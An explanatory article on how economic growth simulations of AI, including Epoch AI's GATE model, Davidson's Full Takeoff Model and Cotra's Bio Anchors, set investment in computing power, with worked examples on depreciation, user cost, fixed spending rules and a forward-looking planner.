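# How AI growth simulations model investment in computing power

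## How a growth simulation turns spending on computers into output

In a simulation of the world economy, the best level of investment in AI for 2025 was about $25 trillion (Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the five firms that build most AI infrastructure, had combined capital spending of $381 billion that year for all purposes (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*).

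A growth simulation is a computer model of a whole economy. The modeler starts with amounts of labor, machines and technology, applies an equation for how much these produce in a year, decides how much of that output goes into new machines, and repeats the calculation for the next year. The $25 trillion figure comes from GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which the research organization Epoch AI released in March 2025. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop in which spending on computing yields AI systems that can do more kinds of work, and more copies of them. These systems take over tasks from people, output rises, and the larger output leaves more to spend on computing. The speed of the loop depends on how much of each year's output goes into computers, and most of the reasoning about that amount comes from the ordinary economics of investment, which is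 much older than AI.

### Stocks, flows and depreciation

A stock is a quantity at one moment, such as the value of all the AI servers standing in data centers on January 1. A flow is a quantity per period, such as the servers that firms install over the following year. Investment is the flow into the stock, and depreciation is the yearly loss from it, as chips fail and newer chips make the old ones uncompetitive. Write K for the stock, I for a year's investment and d for the share of the stock that depreciation removes each year:

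K next year = (1 − d) × K this year + I

If d is 25%, a stock of $600 billion falls to $450 billion after a year with no purchases. Firms have to spend $150 billion a year to keep the stock at $600 billion.

Computers depreciate quickly, and estimates of the rate differ. Wachter and Wachter use 25% a year for AI equipment, which corresponds to a working life of four years, and 7% for other private capital. The GATE paper cites evidence for about 30%. Company accounts imply slower depreciation. Microsoft and Alphabet both extended the assumed life of their servers from four years to six, and Meta moved to five and a half. Amazon had also moved to six, but in February 2025 it cut the assumed life of some equipment to five, citing the pace of AI development. Wachter and Wachter leave open whether the longer lives reflect sturdier machines or optimistic accounting. A data center also includes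 structures and power supply, which depreciate more slowly than computers. If these make up a third of its cost and lose 5% a year, while the equipment loses 20%, the average rate is 15%.

The depreciation rate affects estimates of how much AI equipment exists, because company filings show annual spending more directly than the total stock of equipment. The five firms spent $155 billion on capital projects in 2022, before the surge. If that spending only replaced what wore out, their stock was worth $620 billion at a depreciation rate of 25%, or about $1,030 billion at 15%.

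### Production, and labor that money can buy

A production function is a formula for the output that given inputs yield. Wachter and Wachter use a standard one:

Y = z^(1−a) × K^a

Y is yearly output and K is the stock of equipment. The exponent a, the capital share, is the fraction of output that pays for the equipment, and the simulation uses one third. The term z covers everything else, meaning labor and how productively people and software use the equipment. With a at one third, doubling the equipment alone raises output by 26%, so each further dollar of equipment adds less than the one before. Doubling both K and z doubles output.

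Diminishing returns of this sort ordinarily limit investment. A firm that keeps buying machines runs short of people to work with them, and no amount of spending can produce more adult workers by next year. GATE's default settings have 3.6 billion human workers, growing by 0.25% a year. But anyone with money can order more computers that do the work of people. Potlogea and Ho call AI labor "much more accumulable" than human labor, and they say this one property produces the "explosive growth" (output rising by more than 30% a year) that appears in a range of standard growth models. They put the world's yearly pay for labor at about $50 trillion, which gives a sense of the potential gain.

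*GATE* converts chips into labor by dividing the computing power assigned to a task by the computing power needed to do one person's worth of that task. The result is the number of "digital workers" on the task. If a tenth of a chip can match one person, each chip supplies ten digital workers. On any task that AI can do, *GATE* adds digital and human workers together to get the total labor.

If AI could do every task, people could spend output on more labor as well as more machines. Doubling both would double output, because a shortage of workers would no longer lower returns. Economists call this AK growth, after the formula Y = A × K, in which output (Y) stays proportional to a capital stock (K) that can grow as fast as people reinvest. GATE's economy moves gradually toward that state as AI automates more tasks.

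Before full automation, the tasks that only people can do limit output, because tasks in GATE are complements, meaning that plenty of one is a poor replacement for another. Suppose AI takes over a third of all tasks and digital workers for those tasks become unlimited, while the stock of other capital stays the same. With the default settings, output rises by only 50% if the displaced people do nothing else, and nearly doubles if they all move to the remaining tasks. The assumption that software alone can replace a person at any task pushes the estimates up. In the post announcing the model, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the researchers say that AI would in practice probably need additional equipment, such as robots, and they blame assumptions like this for some unrealistic predictions.

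### Consuming, building, training and running

In GATE, each year's output can go to consumption, computing hardware, research on better hardware, research on better software, and all other capital. Total spending on these uses cannot exceed output, so money spent on chips is not available for consumption that year.

The simulation then divides computing power between training, which builds an AI model, and inference, which runs the finished model to do work. A model needs to be trained only once, because its owner can copy the resulting file of numbers, the model's weights, onto any number of machines. Inference uses computing power every time the model runs. In GATE, more training widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and more inference puts more digital workers on the tasks already within range. Each can partly substitute for the other. Using 10 to 100 times more computing power for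 inference makes up for a training run about 10 times smaller, but this works only across a few factors of ten. Beyond that, automating a harder task requires training a bigger model. Computing power used for training adds nothing to this year's output, so training resembles building a data center, even though it appears in no construction budget.

GATE tracks effective compute, which is the number of operations the hardware can perform multiplied by the efficiency of the software. At the model's starting date, a dollar of hardware performs about 10^18 operations a year (a $30,000 chip performs roughly 10^15 a second). Better software improves every chip already in place, whereas benefiting from better chips requires buying new ones. The studies that *GATE* relies on find that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. If that requirement halved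 every 12 months, hardware that lost a quarter of its capacity over a year, with no replacements, could still do 50% more work at the end of the year than at the start.

### What a dollar of equipment has to earn

None of this yet fixes the amount of spending. The simplest way to fix it is to ask when one more dollar of equipment pays. Suppose investors can earn a return r elsewhere at similar risk, and will not fund a project that promises less. This r is the required return. An investor who buys a dollar of equipment today has, a year later, the extra output that it produced plus the part of it that survives, which is worth 1 − d if hardware prices hold steady. The purchase pays if

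extra output + (1 − d) ≥ 1 + r

or, after rearranging, if the extra output is at least r + d. Economists call r + d the user cost, the yearly cost of holding a dollar of equipment. Wachter and Wachter take a required return of 15% for AI from a baseline by the investment company Vanguard, whose range runs from 10% to 25%. Adding depreciation of 25% gives a user cost of 40 cents a year on the dollar. For the rest of the economy they assume a 5% return and 7% depreciation, or 12 cents.

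With the production function above, one more dollar of equipment adds a × (z/K)^(1−a) to yearly output. That amount falls as K grows. Investors therefore keep buying until it has dropped to the user cost, and the stock at which they stop is the desired stock:

desired stock = z × (a / (r + d))^(1/(1−a))

In this formula, the desired stock is proportional to z, so if better AI makes equipment twice as productive in this sense, firms want twice as much of it. The desired stock is also proportional to (r + d)^(−1/(1−a)). When a is one third, the exponent is −1.5, so a 10% higher user cost cuts the desired stock by about 13%.

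The exponent depends heavily on a. If a were two thirds, it would be −3, and the same 10% rise in the user cost would cut the desired stock by a quarter. As a approaches one, returns stop diminishing, and the desired stock either collapses or grows without limit, depending on whether equipment earns less or more than its user cost. Full automation pushes a toward one, because equipment then does labor's job as well as its own. This helps explain why simulations of advanced AI produce such extreme levels of investment, and why modest changes in their assumptions can change the results so much.

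### A worked example

Suppose the compute stock is $600 billion, close to the $620 billion that Wachter and Wachter infer for 2022. (Their figure counts warehouses and offices as AI capital, so the true stock was probably smaller.) Depreciation is 25% a year, the required return is 15%, the capital share is one third, and the stock is at its desired level. Each year, a dollar of equipment then earns exactly its user cost of 40 cents, the stock produces $720 billion of output, and firms spend $150 billion on replacement.

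Now suppose AI improves and z rises to 2.5 times its old value. The desired stock rises in the same proportion, to $1,500 billion. Output jumps to about $1,330 billion before firms install any new chips, because the existing machines have become more useful. Another dollar of equipment would now earn about 74 cents a year, against an annual cost of 40 cents. If nothing limits investment, firms raise their stock to the desired level at once. Since $450 billion of the original $600 billion survives the year, they buy the other $1,050 billion.

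| $ billions | Stock at start of year | Lost to depreciation | Investment | Stock at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 600 | 150 | 150 | 600 |
| Year of the surge | 600 | 150 | 1,050 | 1,500 |
| Every year after | 1,500 | 375 | 375 | 1,500 |

Investment rises sevenfold, to $1,050 billion, as firms expand their stock to two and a half times its original size. Firms need the $900 billion of expansion only once, so investment then falls by almost two thirds, to the $375 billion a year needed for replacement. Output settles at $1,800 billion.

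The improvement in the example is a realistic size, at least if firms are investing sensibly. Wachter and Wachter reverse this reasoning. They start with the five firms' capital spending for 2024 to 2027, part of it forecast, and calculate that z would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to make it worthwhile. They acknowledge that managers caught up in a bubble would spend the same money, so the calculation shows what firms believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

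They also treat the one-year spike as an artifact of assuming that nothing slows investment down. A similar artifact appears when the desired stock falls. If it dropped from $1,500 billion to $1,000 billion a year after the surge, $1,125 billion of equipment would survive, and under the same arithmetic firms would sell $125 billion of used chips and buildings at full value.

Real investors face obstacles that the example leaves out, and each either reduces the stock of equipment firms want or slows them in reaching it. A higher required return raises the user cost, so firms want less than $1,500 billion of equipment. Construction also takes time. According to *GATE*, a chip factory takes roughly 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. Firms that have to wait for one may still want the full $1,500 billion, but they spread the $900 billion of expansion over several years.

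## Spending that follows a fixed rule

Firms in the worked example compare what a dollar of equipment earns with what it costs to hold. Instead, two influential models of AI progress each use a fixed spending rule, a formula that sets AI spending from a growth rate or a share of output, regardless of whether the spending is profitable.

### One percent of a nation's output

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, forecasts when AI might transform the economy. Cotra estimated the computing power such an AI would need from biological quantities, such as the number of operations a human brain performs. To turn that estimate into a date, she assumed that a developer would spend $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025, and that this amount would double every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the gross domestic product (GDP, a country's yearly output) of the largest economy.

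For the United States, the ceiling is roughly $200 billion. Starting from $1 billion, spending reaches it after seven to eight doublings, or about fifteen years, and then grows only as fast as GDP, around 3% a year. The rule covers a single training run, so it leaves out spending on the chips that run finished models, which may be far larger.

Cotra considered tying the ceiling to world output but decided against it because people coordinate less well across the world than within something the size of a nation, and because national spending offered more examples for comparison. She said she would have wanted a lower percentage if she had used world output. The obvious objection to using national output is that AI companies sell everywhere and may see the world economy as their base. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a ceiling of 1% of world output would allow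 about four times as much spending. If spending doubled every two years, the growth phase would last another four years.

She was unsure about the ceiling and sketched a way to replace it. A modeler could estimate how much value a transformative AI would create for the world, how much of that value its developer could keep, and how large the developer is, and then work out how much a rational firm would invest. She guessed that real spending would more likely fall short of that amount than exceed it, because firms might not be able to raise the money.

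### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's framework into a model of the whole economy, the Full Takeoff Model. He wanted to know how long the world would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020.

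*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out a model with three production functions, for goods and services, chip research and software research. All three use labor, capital and effective compute. At each small time step, the simulation multiplies the dollars spent on the largest training run by the operations each dollar buys and by software efficiency. The product is the run's effective compute, which determines which tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess is that AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks after a run equivalent to 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms, and all of them after a run equivalent to 10^36. Each newly automated task raises output and speeds up research, so the next step begins with better chips, better software and a larger economy.

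Spending for each purpose grows at its own rate. Until AI reaches a certain level of usefulness, research spending keeps growing at its past pace, with inputs to chip research rising by about 4% a year and labor in software research by about 20%. Then investors "wake up", in Davidson's phrase, and spending grows at the rates below.

| Type of spending | Yearly growth after investors notice | Basis for the figure | Ceiling |
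|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips | 22% (doubling about every three years) | Recent chip sales, time to build a chip factory, munitions output in wartime | A share of world output |
| Share of those chips in the largest training run | 72% | Davidson's guess | Run costs about 1% of world output |
| Research on chips | 17% | Past research budgets, including US defense and space research after the Second World War | 1% of world output |
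| Research on software | 25% | Davidson's forecast, with rough data on past spending | A share of world output |

Davidson also describes the second rate as growth of about three times a year, which does not match 72%. His rates compound continuously, so a quantity growing at 72% only about doubles in a year, and tripling would need 110%. His other figures fit the lower rate. He has the effective compute of the largest run growing about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold once its share of the world's chips stops rising, a twofold difference.

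This kind of rule can be slow to take effect, as it is for chip research. Davidson estimates that each doubling of all the money ever spent on chip research produces roughly five doublings in operations per dollar. But that total changes slowly when yearly spending changes. If growth in yearly spending rises from 5% to 17%, the total takes about eight years to reach even 10% growth. Davidson found this forecast "a little slow". He thought a one-time jump to more than double the old budget was plausible, though he doubted that the research sector could use so much money well at once. The model does not include such a jump.

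In the simulation, economic growth affects the training budget more directly than any other factor. If AI raises growth in world output from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows 4 percentage points faster, and the effect would be the same if something else had raised growth.

Under the spending rules alone, the world would go from 20% to full automation in about twelve years. When Davidson also lets AI help with research and production, the time falls to about five years.

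### The moment investors notice

Davidson's best guess is that investors wake up when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, though a footnote in the copy published by the grant maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gives the threshold as 3%. Davidson estimates that people earn about half of the world's $100 trillion output, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. By the same arithmetic, automating 6% would be worth $3 trillion a year, and 3% would be worth $1.5 trillion. When he wrote, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion.

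Profit plays a small part here. In Davidson's definition, AI can "readily" automate a task only if organizations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year. Reaching the threshold therefore depends on whether AI is worth using. After investors cross it, spending grows at the same rates whether AI equipment returns 5% a year or 500%.

The threshold also depends on how much more compute it takes to automate every task than to automate 20% of them, a ratio that has little to do with investors. The modeler enters this ratio along with the compute needed to automate every task. According to a critic who read the code, the code also uses the ratio to space out the milestones below 20%. With the default ratio of 10,000, automating 5% of tasks takes about 27 times less compute than automating 20%. With a ratio of 10 million, it takes about 316 times less.

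If a modeler assumes that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than the default, but leaves the requirement for 20% unchanged, investors in the simulation notice AI about two and a half years earlier. This happens because the code also makes the easiest tasks easier, which has no obvious real-world justification. A modeler can correct the problem by fixing the early milestones separately, as the critic did, but anyone who uses the date of the investment surge as a forecast should know how it arises.

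### Dividing the chips

The model also allocates computing power by schedule. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips could grow 1,000 to 10,000 times, and that by 2030 the remaining room for growth would shrink to between 10 and 100 times. A few years after investors notice, the largest run uses about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. AI systems doing software research use up to about 20%, and the rest goes to AI systems doing chip research and to producing goods and services.

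The simulation doesn't compare what the next chip would be worth in training with what it would be worth in inference. A better rule might change little, because Davidson found that a shortage of chips for inference rarely held automation back. On his best guesses, by the time a developer could carry out the 10^36 run, the world would have enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies of the resulting model. Because of this abundance, he added a way to substitute inference for training. OpenAI had found that having a model generate 100 solutions to a math problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. If developers can make up for a smaller training run in this way, Davidson's best-guess date for full automation is about five years earlier.

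### Why the model does not ask whether AI pays

Davidson lists the missing profit motive as a limitation of his work. He writes that the model makes "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes before and after investors notice. He called this a significant weakness in reply to a reader's questions.

He accepted it partly because growth could be funded in more than one way. AI companies might reinvest their revenue, or impressive demonstrations might attract outside money, so he estimated the overall rate instead of modeling either route. He also thought it was fairly safe to predict that investment would rise. AI systems well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while investment in AI was in the tens of billions, which left room for rapid growth by almost any route. To estimate the pace, he looked at industries that had faced a sudden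 surge in demand.

A rough spending rule may be good enough for studying how fast AI improves. Davidson varied his model's settings one at a time, and none of the seven that mattered most for his result was a growth rate of investment. The largest influences were the compute needed for full automation and the gap between 20% and 100% automation. He chose the range for each setting himself, so the test covers only the values he thought worth trying. Compared with Cotra's assumptions, his faster growth in training budgets brings full automation forward by about two years, while help from earlier AI systems brings it forward by about six. The choice of rule matters more in a forecast of spending, because the rule determines the result.

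Davidson described one scenario that his growth rates would miss. Even after many investors had noticed AI's potential, AI companies might keep too little of the value they create to raise money for training runs costing much more than, say, $5 billion. The model produces this scenario only if the user sets a lower ceiling on spending.

Fixed rules are easy to adjust, which is a strength of the approach. Epoch AI wrote the code for the Full Takeoff Model, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* announced a public website where anyone can change the settings and run the model. A skeptic who thinks a growth rate of 22% is too fast can enter 10%. Modelers can also refit a rule when new data arrive, and a later update to the model raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5 times a year to about 12. GATE derives spending from its expected benefits, so the same skeptic could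 not simply set the growth rate and would have to change beliefs about returns or the uncertainty around them. Potlogea and Ho expect that uncertainty to dampen investment.

### A constant share of output

Under an older kind of rule, people invest the same fraction of output every year. The standard textbook model of growth, which the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, works this way. Simulations of a fully automated economy sometimes use this rule because the modeler then doesn't have to specify what savers want.

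In a simple version, investors put a share s of the existing economy's output each year into factories that robots run entirely. The robot sector also reinvests everything it makes, which by itself would expand the sector at a continuous rate g. If the rest of the economy stays the same size, with yearly output Y, the robot sector's capital after t years is

K = (s × Y / g) × (e^(g × t) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the robot sector produces as much as the old economy. If it takes v dollars of capital to produce a dollar of yearly output, that happens after

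t = ln(1 + g × v / s) / g

This example assumes g is 50% a year and v is 3. About 13% of US GDP currently goes into buildings, housing and equipment. If investors redirected all of that to the robot sector, output would double in about five years. Doubling would take ten years if they invested 1% of GDP, and a little under fifteen if they invested 0.1%. Cutting the share by a factor of 130 therefore only about triples the doubling time.

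Investment decisions still matter, because the formula contains a second spending rule, under which the owners of the robot sector always reinvest all its output. The result depends mostly on this rule. If the owners consumed half of what the sector would otherwise add to itself, g would fall to 25%, and even the 13% share would take almost eight years.

### The rules in the worked example

In the worked example, an improvement in AI raises the desired stock from $600 billion to $1,500 billion. With no limits on spending, firms spent $1,050 billion in the first year and $375 billion in each later year. Under one fixed rule, spending instead starts at its old level of $150 billion and grows by 50% a year, regardless of returns. The table shows the resulting stock, and its last column shows the stock if firms keep spending a constant share of what their equipment produces. That share is about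 21%, because before the improvement they spent $150 billion of the $720 billion produced.

| Year | Spending, growing 50% a year ($ billions) | Stock at end of year ($ billions) | Yearly earnings of one more dollar of equipment | Stock with a constant 21% share ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 675 | 68 cents | 726 |
| 2 | 338 | 844 | 59 cents | 839 |
| 3 | 506 | 1,139 | 48 cents | 938 |
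| 4 | 759 | 1,614 | 38 cents | 1,025 |
| 5 | 1,139 | 2,349 | 30 cents | 1,099 |
| 6 | 1,709 | 3,471 | 23 cents | 1,162 |

Under the growth rule, spending is too low for the first three years. Another dollar of equipment would earn well over its user cost of 40 cents, so a firm that could borrow freely would buy more. In the fourth year the stock passes $1,500 billion, beyond which another dollar earns less than its user cost, but spending keeps growing. By the end of the sixth year an extra dollar earns 23 cents, less than the 25 cents lost to depreciation alone. In the seventh year, spending would reach $2,563 billion, more than the $2,381 billion that all the equipment produces.

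A ceiling on yearly spending stops this, but the stock stops at the desired level only if the ceiling is chosen well. When yearly spending is constant, the stock settles where depreciation equals spending. At a depreciation rate of 25%, that is four times yearly spending. A ceiling of $375 billion would therefore hold the stock at $1,500 billion, while a ceiling of 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion, would let it climb toward $4,000 billion. To pick the right ceiling, a modeler would first have to calculate the desired stock, which the rule was meant to avoid.

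The growth rule does worse if the improvement never arrives. The desired stock stays at $600 billion, but the actual stock follows the same path to $1,614 billion, and by the end of the fourth year an extra dollar earns 21 cents. Real investors would presumably have stopped long before then. They might also have invested faster than the rule if AI had turned out better than expected, since the rule would spend the same $225 billion in the first year even if the improvement were ten times as large.

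Still, the growth rule's early spending looks more like that of real firms than a sevenfold jump does. Capital spending by the five largest builders of AI infrastructure rose by an average of about 35% a year from 2022 to 2025. A growth rate fitted to such a record includes the effects of construction delays, cautious lenders and everything else that slowed firms down, so the modeler doesn't have to identify them. But the modeler then can't tell which of those obstacles would ease if AI became much more profitable.

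The constant share is slower after the first year. After four years, the stock has covered a little under half of the distance from $600 billion to its desired level of $1,500 billion, and after ten years it is only about $1,330 billion. It does eventually settle at the desired level, without a ceiling, because 21% was already the right share of output to spend given the required return and the depreciation rate, and better AI does not change that share in this example. The right share does depend on the required return. If investors began to demand 30% a year instead of 15%, the desired stock would fall to about $930 billion, but firms following the constant share would keep building toward $1,500 billion.

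## Spending chosen by a planner who looks ahead

In GATE, a model by researchers at Epoch AI, a single imagined planner directs the whole world economy and divides each year's output so that people are as well off as possible over time. Unlike a fixed spending rule, the planner spends more on AI equipment when it becomes more productive.

The planner comes from standard growth theory. In the textbook version, the Ramsey-Cass-Koopmans model, the only investment is in ordinary machines and buildings, and the planner decides each year how much to consume and how much to save. *GATE* adds more ways to invest, and one of them, computing power, can do the work of people. The researchers also had a practical reason for using a planner, since a model with separate companies would have required assumptions about how many AI firms there are, how hard they compete and who profits from new ideas.

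### What the planner maximizes

The planner's goal is a single number for the welfare of everyone, now and in the future:

welfare = sum over all years t of e^(−(β − n) × t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person in year t, and the first factor is the weight the planner gives to that year. By default, the planner discounts the future at a rate β of 5% a year, and the population grows at a rate n of 0.25% a year. The planner subtracts n from β because a growing population means more people benefit. With these settings, satisfaction ten years from now counts 62% as much as satisfaction today, and satisfaction thirty years from now counts 24% as much.

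The rest of the formula converts consumption into satisfaction. The setting η, 1.45 by default, fixes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Once a person's consumption has doubled, another dollar adds only 37% as much satisfaction as before. This holds investment back, because the people who gain from it will probably be much richer than the people who sacrifice for it today.

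### Two budgets

The planner divides output and computing power separately each year:

consumption + chips + hardware research + software research + other capital ≤ output

training + inference ≤ effective compute

World output starts at $110 trillion. The world initially spends $200 billion a year on computing hardware, $100 billion on hardware research and $5 billion on software research.

Money spent on chips adds to effective compute, which the equation below tracks. C is effective compute, S is the efficiency of the software, H is the number of operations a year that a dollar of new hardware performs, g is the growth rate of software efficiency and d is the depreciation rate:

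change in C = g × C − d × C + (dollars of new chips) × H × S

At the start, g is 70% a year and d is 30%, so existing machines gain 40% a year in effective capacity. The dollars in the last term are those left after paying the extra cost of expanding quickly.

Research sets the pace of improvement. For software, the equation is

growth rate of S = constant × (research spending)^0.14 / S^0.32

Doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. Each doubling of software efficiency slows further progress by about 20%, because the easier improvements come first. To keep the original pace through one doubling, the planner has to spend almost five times as much on software research. For hardware, a 46% increase is enough. Both kinds of progress also slow as they approach a limit. The hardware limit is 100,000 times today's efficiency. The software limit is 10,000 times in the *GATE*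 table of defaults but 100,000 times in the accompanying text.

The largest training run has the simplest equation:

change in the largest training run = effective compute spent on training that year

The run begins at 5 × 10^25 operations and only grows. Real developers usually start new models from scratch, but the researchers argue that this hardly matters when training budgets grow exponentially. If the amount added rises tenfold each year, the latest year accounts for about 90% of the total.

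### More tasks or more digital workers

AI can do 10% of tasks until its capability, measured in training operations, reaches about 10^30.6. Each tenfold increase after that adds about 15 percentage points, and at 10^36.5 AI can do all tasks.

More computing power per job can stand in for a larger training run, and the inference multiplier measures how much more the model uses:

capability = largest training run × (inference multiplier)^(1/2)

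In the paper's example, a model trained with 10^30 operations and given 100 times more inference can do tasks that would otherwise need a training run of 10^31 operations. By default, inference can be increased by a factor of at most 100,000, which is equivalent to a training run about 316 times larger.

This trade-off lets automation start much sooner. With the multiplier at its maximum, a training run of about 10^28 operations can start raising the share of tasks that AI can do. In the default settings, the hardware available for running AI at the start of 2025 performs 10^28 operations a year. A planner who used all of it for training could complete a run of that size in little more than a year without buying any more chips, which helps explain why growth in the simulation speeds up so early.

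But extra inference takes a lot of computing power for hard tasks. If the training run is ten times too small for a task, each digital worker on that task needs 100 times as much computing power. For example, a task about three quarters of the way from the easiest to the hardest might need a training run of 10^35 operations. With a run that large, a digital worker on the task uses about 10^22 operations a year, a third of what a $30,000 chip performs. With a run of 10^34, the same worker needs about 30 chips.

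Enlarging the run from 10^34 to 10^35 operations takes another 9 × 10^34 operations and saves nearly 10^24 operations a year for each digital worker on the task. The savings match the added operations within a year if about 100 billion digital workers do the task, or within ten years if 10 billion do. No single task is likely to need that many workers, but the larger run also reduces the inference needed for every harder task. For the hardest task, it cuts inference from 100,000 times the minimum to 1,000 times. At 100,000 times the minimum, a single digital worker would take up about three million of today's chips, so nobody would use AI for the task even though it could do it in principle.

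Because tasks in GATE are complements, adding digital workers to tasks that AI can already do brings diminishing returns. The table shows the most the economy could produce if digital workers were unlimited on every automated task, displaced people moved smoothly to the remaining tasks, and other capital stayed the same. The figures follow from GATE's default production function.

| Share of tasks that AI can do | Highest possible output, relative to the starting economy |
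|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.6 |
| 70% | 6.1 |
| 90% | 38 |

Inference moves the economy toward its current limit, and training raises the limit. The planner shifts computing power between them until one more unit would add the same amount to welfare in either use.

In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub asked for a better justification of the trade-off. Developers generally charge the most per unit of text for their largest models, which seems to contradict the assumption that a larger model is cheaper to run on a given task. A larger model might still be cheaper overall if it reached the answer with less text. Golub guessed that the researchers had this in mind and wanted them to show it with numbers.

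### Solving for every year at once

No formula gives the planner's best choices, so a computer searches for them. Each year, the planner divides output into five shares and computing power into two. The shares in each group must add up to one, which leaves five free choices a year. The search covers 160 years, so the computer has to find 800 numbers.

It starts with a guess for all 800 numbers, simulates the economy over the whole period and calculates total welfare. Then it adjusts the numbers in the direction that raises welfare and simulates again, until further adjustments no longer help. This method is called gradient descent. Users see only the first 80 years. The simulation includes another 80 because the planner would otherwise have no reason to save anything beyond the last visible year. By year 160, the weight on satisfaction has fallen to about 0.05%, so ending the calculation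 there has little effect.

A search of this kind can settle on a plan that beats all similar plans but isn't the best overall. The appendix of *GATE* has a leftover drafting note to explain how the method avoids this, but no explanation follows. The researchers run two checks. The first compares the solution with the best plan from a much simpler set of choices, which should never do better. The second solves the problem again with a different satisfaction formula at high levels of consumption, then tests whether the new plan beats the first one under the original formula. Epoch AI still warns in its user guide of errors for some settings, and suggests changing a setting slightly to see whether a surprising result holds.

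The program solves for all years at once, so the planner has perfect foresight. In 2025, the planner already knows how much computing power each task will take to automate and how fast chips will improve in 2040, and so never has a reason to change the plan.

In the worked example, better AI raises the desired stock of equipment from $600 billion to $1,500 billion. Suppose the improvement arrives on January 1, 2030. Firms that learn of it that day produce about $1,330 billion over the year with the equipment they have. Firms that knew in advance would have bought the extra $900 billion of equipment during 2029 and would produce $1,800 billion. Holding the extra equipment for the year costs 40 cents on the dollar, or $360 billion, so knowing in advance earns them about $110 billion more. If they were mistaken and AI did not improve, the extra equipment would add only about $260 billion of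 output, and they would be about $100 billion worse off that year.

Unlike the firms in the example, which wait for AI to improve, GATE's planner pays for the training and research that improve it. The planner accepts years of costs because the payoff is certain. By default, full automation takes exactly 10^36.5 operations, although the researchers think anything from 10^33 to 10^41 is plausible, a hundred-million-fold range. An optional setting makes the planner unsure how far automation can go.

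### The default results

With the default settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of gross world product. AI spending rises roughly eightyfold in the first year, from starting budgets of about $305 billion for chips and the two kinds of research combined. The $25 trillion is nearly as much as the world now saves for all purposes, which *GATE* puts at 27% of output.

Output then grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks, but rates above 30% generally require AI to do 50% to 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho wrote that they had expected rapid growth from full automation and were surprised to see it so much earlier. The result is less surprising given the table of output limits, which shows that going from 10% to 30% automation allows output to rise by half even if the other capital stays fixed. In the simulation, that capital grows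 too.

They called the default growth path "far too aggressive to be plausible" and said 23% was extremely unlikely to be right. Epoch's researchers had written three optional settings to moderate the results: one that limits the returns to research, the uncertainty setting, and one that keeps displaced workers from changing tasks. With all three on, growth is still 12% a year once AI does 40% of tasks, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Potlogea and Ho left the settings off by default because they worried that adding more of them would amount to forcing the model to give the answer they wanted. Epoch AI tells users that the outputs depend on the assumptions and are not its own forecasts, and that the general patterns deserve more trust than the numbers.

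### What one year is worth

The investment figure depends on the value of reaching full automation sooner. Potlogea and Ho argue that once AI could do every job, it would capture much of the $50 trillion the world pays for labor each year. If full automation arrives one year earlier, the world gets one additional year of that income. The table shows what the additional year is worth today, depending on how far away that year is and what return investors require.

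| Years until the additional $50 trillion | Value today at a 5% return | Value today at a 15% return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $39 trillion | $25 trillion |
| 10 | $31 trillion | $12 trillion |
| 20 | $19 trillion | $3 trillion |

Arriving earlier also costs more, since chips and software will be better if developers wait. At GATE's starting rates, software efficiency grows by 70% a year and hardware efficiency by 27.5%, both compounding continuously, so doing a training run of a given size a year sooner costs about 2.65 times as much. If the final run would cost $1 trillion in its planned year, moving it up by a year costs another $1.65 trillion and brings in $50 trillion. Moving it up remains worthwhile until the planned cost reaches about $30 trillion, where the additional cost equals the gain. GATE's planner solves a much larger problem, with many runs and gradual automation, but this rough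 calculation already gives spending in the tens of trillions.

An investor who replaces workers with cheaper machines gains the wages they used to earn, but the workers lose them. The planner counts everyone's consumption, so moving income from workers to the owners of computers does not raise the total. The planner's gain comes from the extra output of a larger workforce. If other capital stays the same, raising output by $50 trillion in GATE's production function takes about 78% more labor on every task, or 2.8 billion digital workers alongside the 3.6 billion human ones. That is a modest number by the model's standards once AI can do every task. An economy with many more digital workers would gain far more than $50 trillion, so the wage bill probably underestimates the planner's gain.

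### Whether investors or the model are wrong

The planner's AI investment for 2025 is nearly 70 times the total capital spending that year of the five largest builders of AI infrastructure. Either the world is investing far too little, or the model omits something that investors can see.

Potlogea and Ho lean somewhat toward the first explanation. They argue that if the simulation is even roughly right, AI spending is too cautious, not excessive as people who call it a bubble believe. They say the result should move readers at least somewhat toward this view, though readers should also weigh the harm that faster AI development could do.

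Potlogea and Ho list several reasons why investors might hold back. AI companies may capture only a small part of the benefits they create. Investors may be unsure how far automation will go. Governments might restrict the use of AI or heavily tax its profits. Physical work may be costly to automate because it needs robots. People may also dislike unfamiliar risks, assume that the future will resemble the past, or do what everyone else does. Potlogea and Ho could not say which of these reasons matters most.

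They tested the first two brakes. The brake on research returns hardly changed investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty, with an even chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, reduced AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. Together, the two brakes cut spending by a factor of 1.6, but matching actual spending would require cutting it by a factor of nearly 70.

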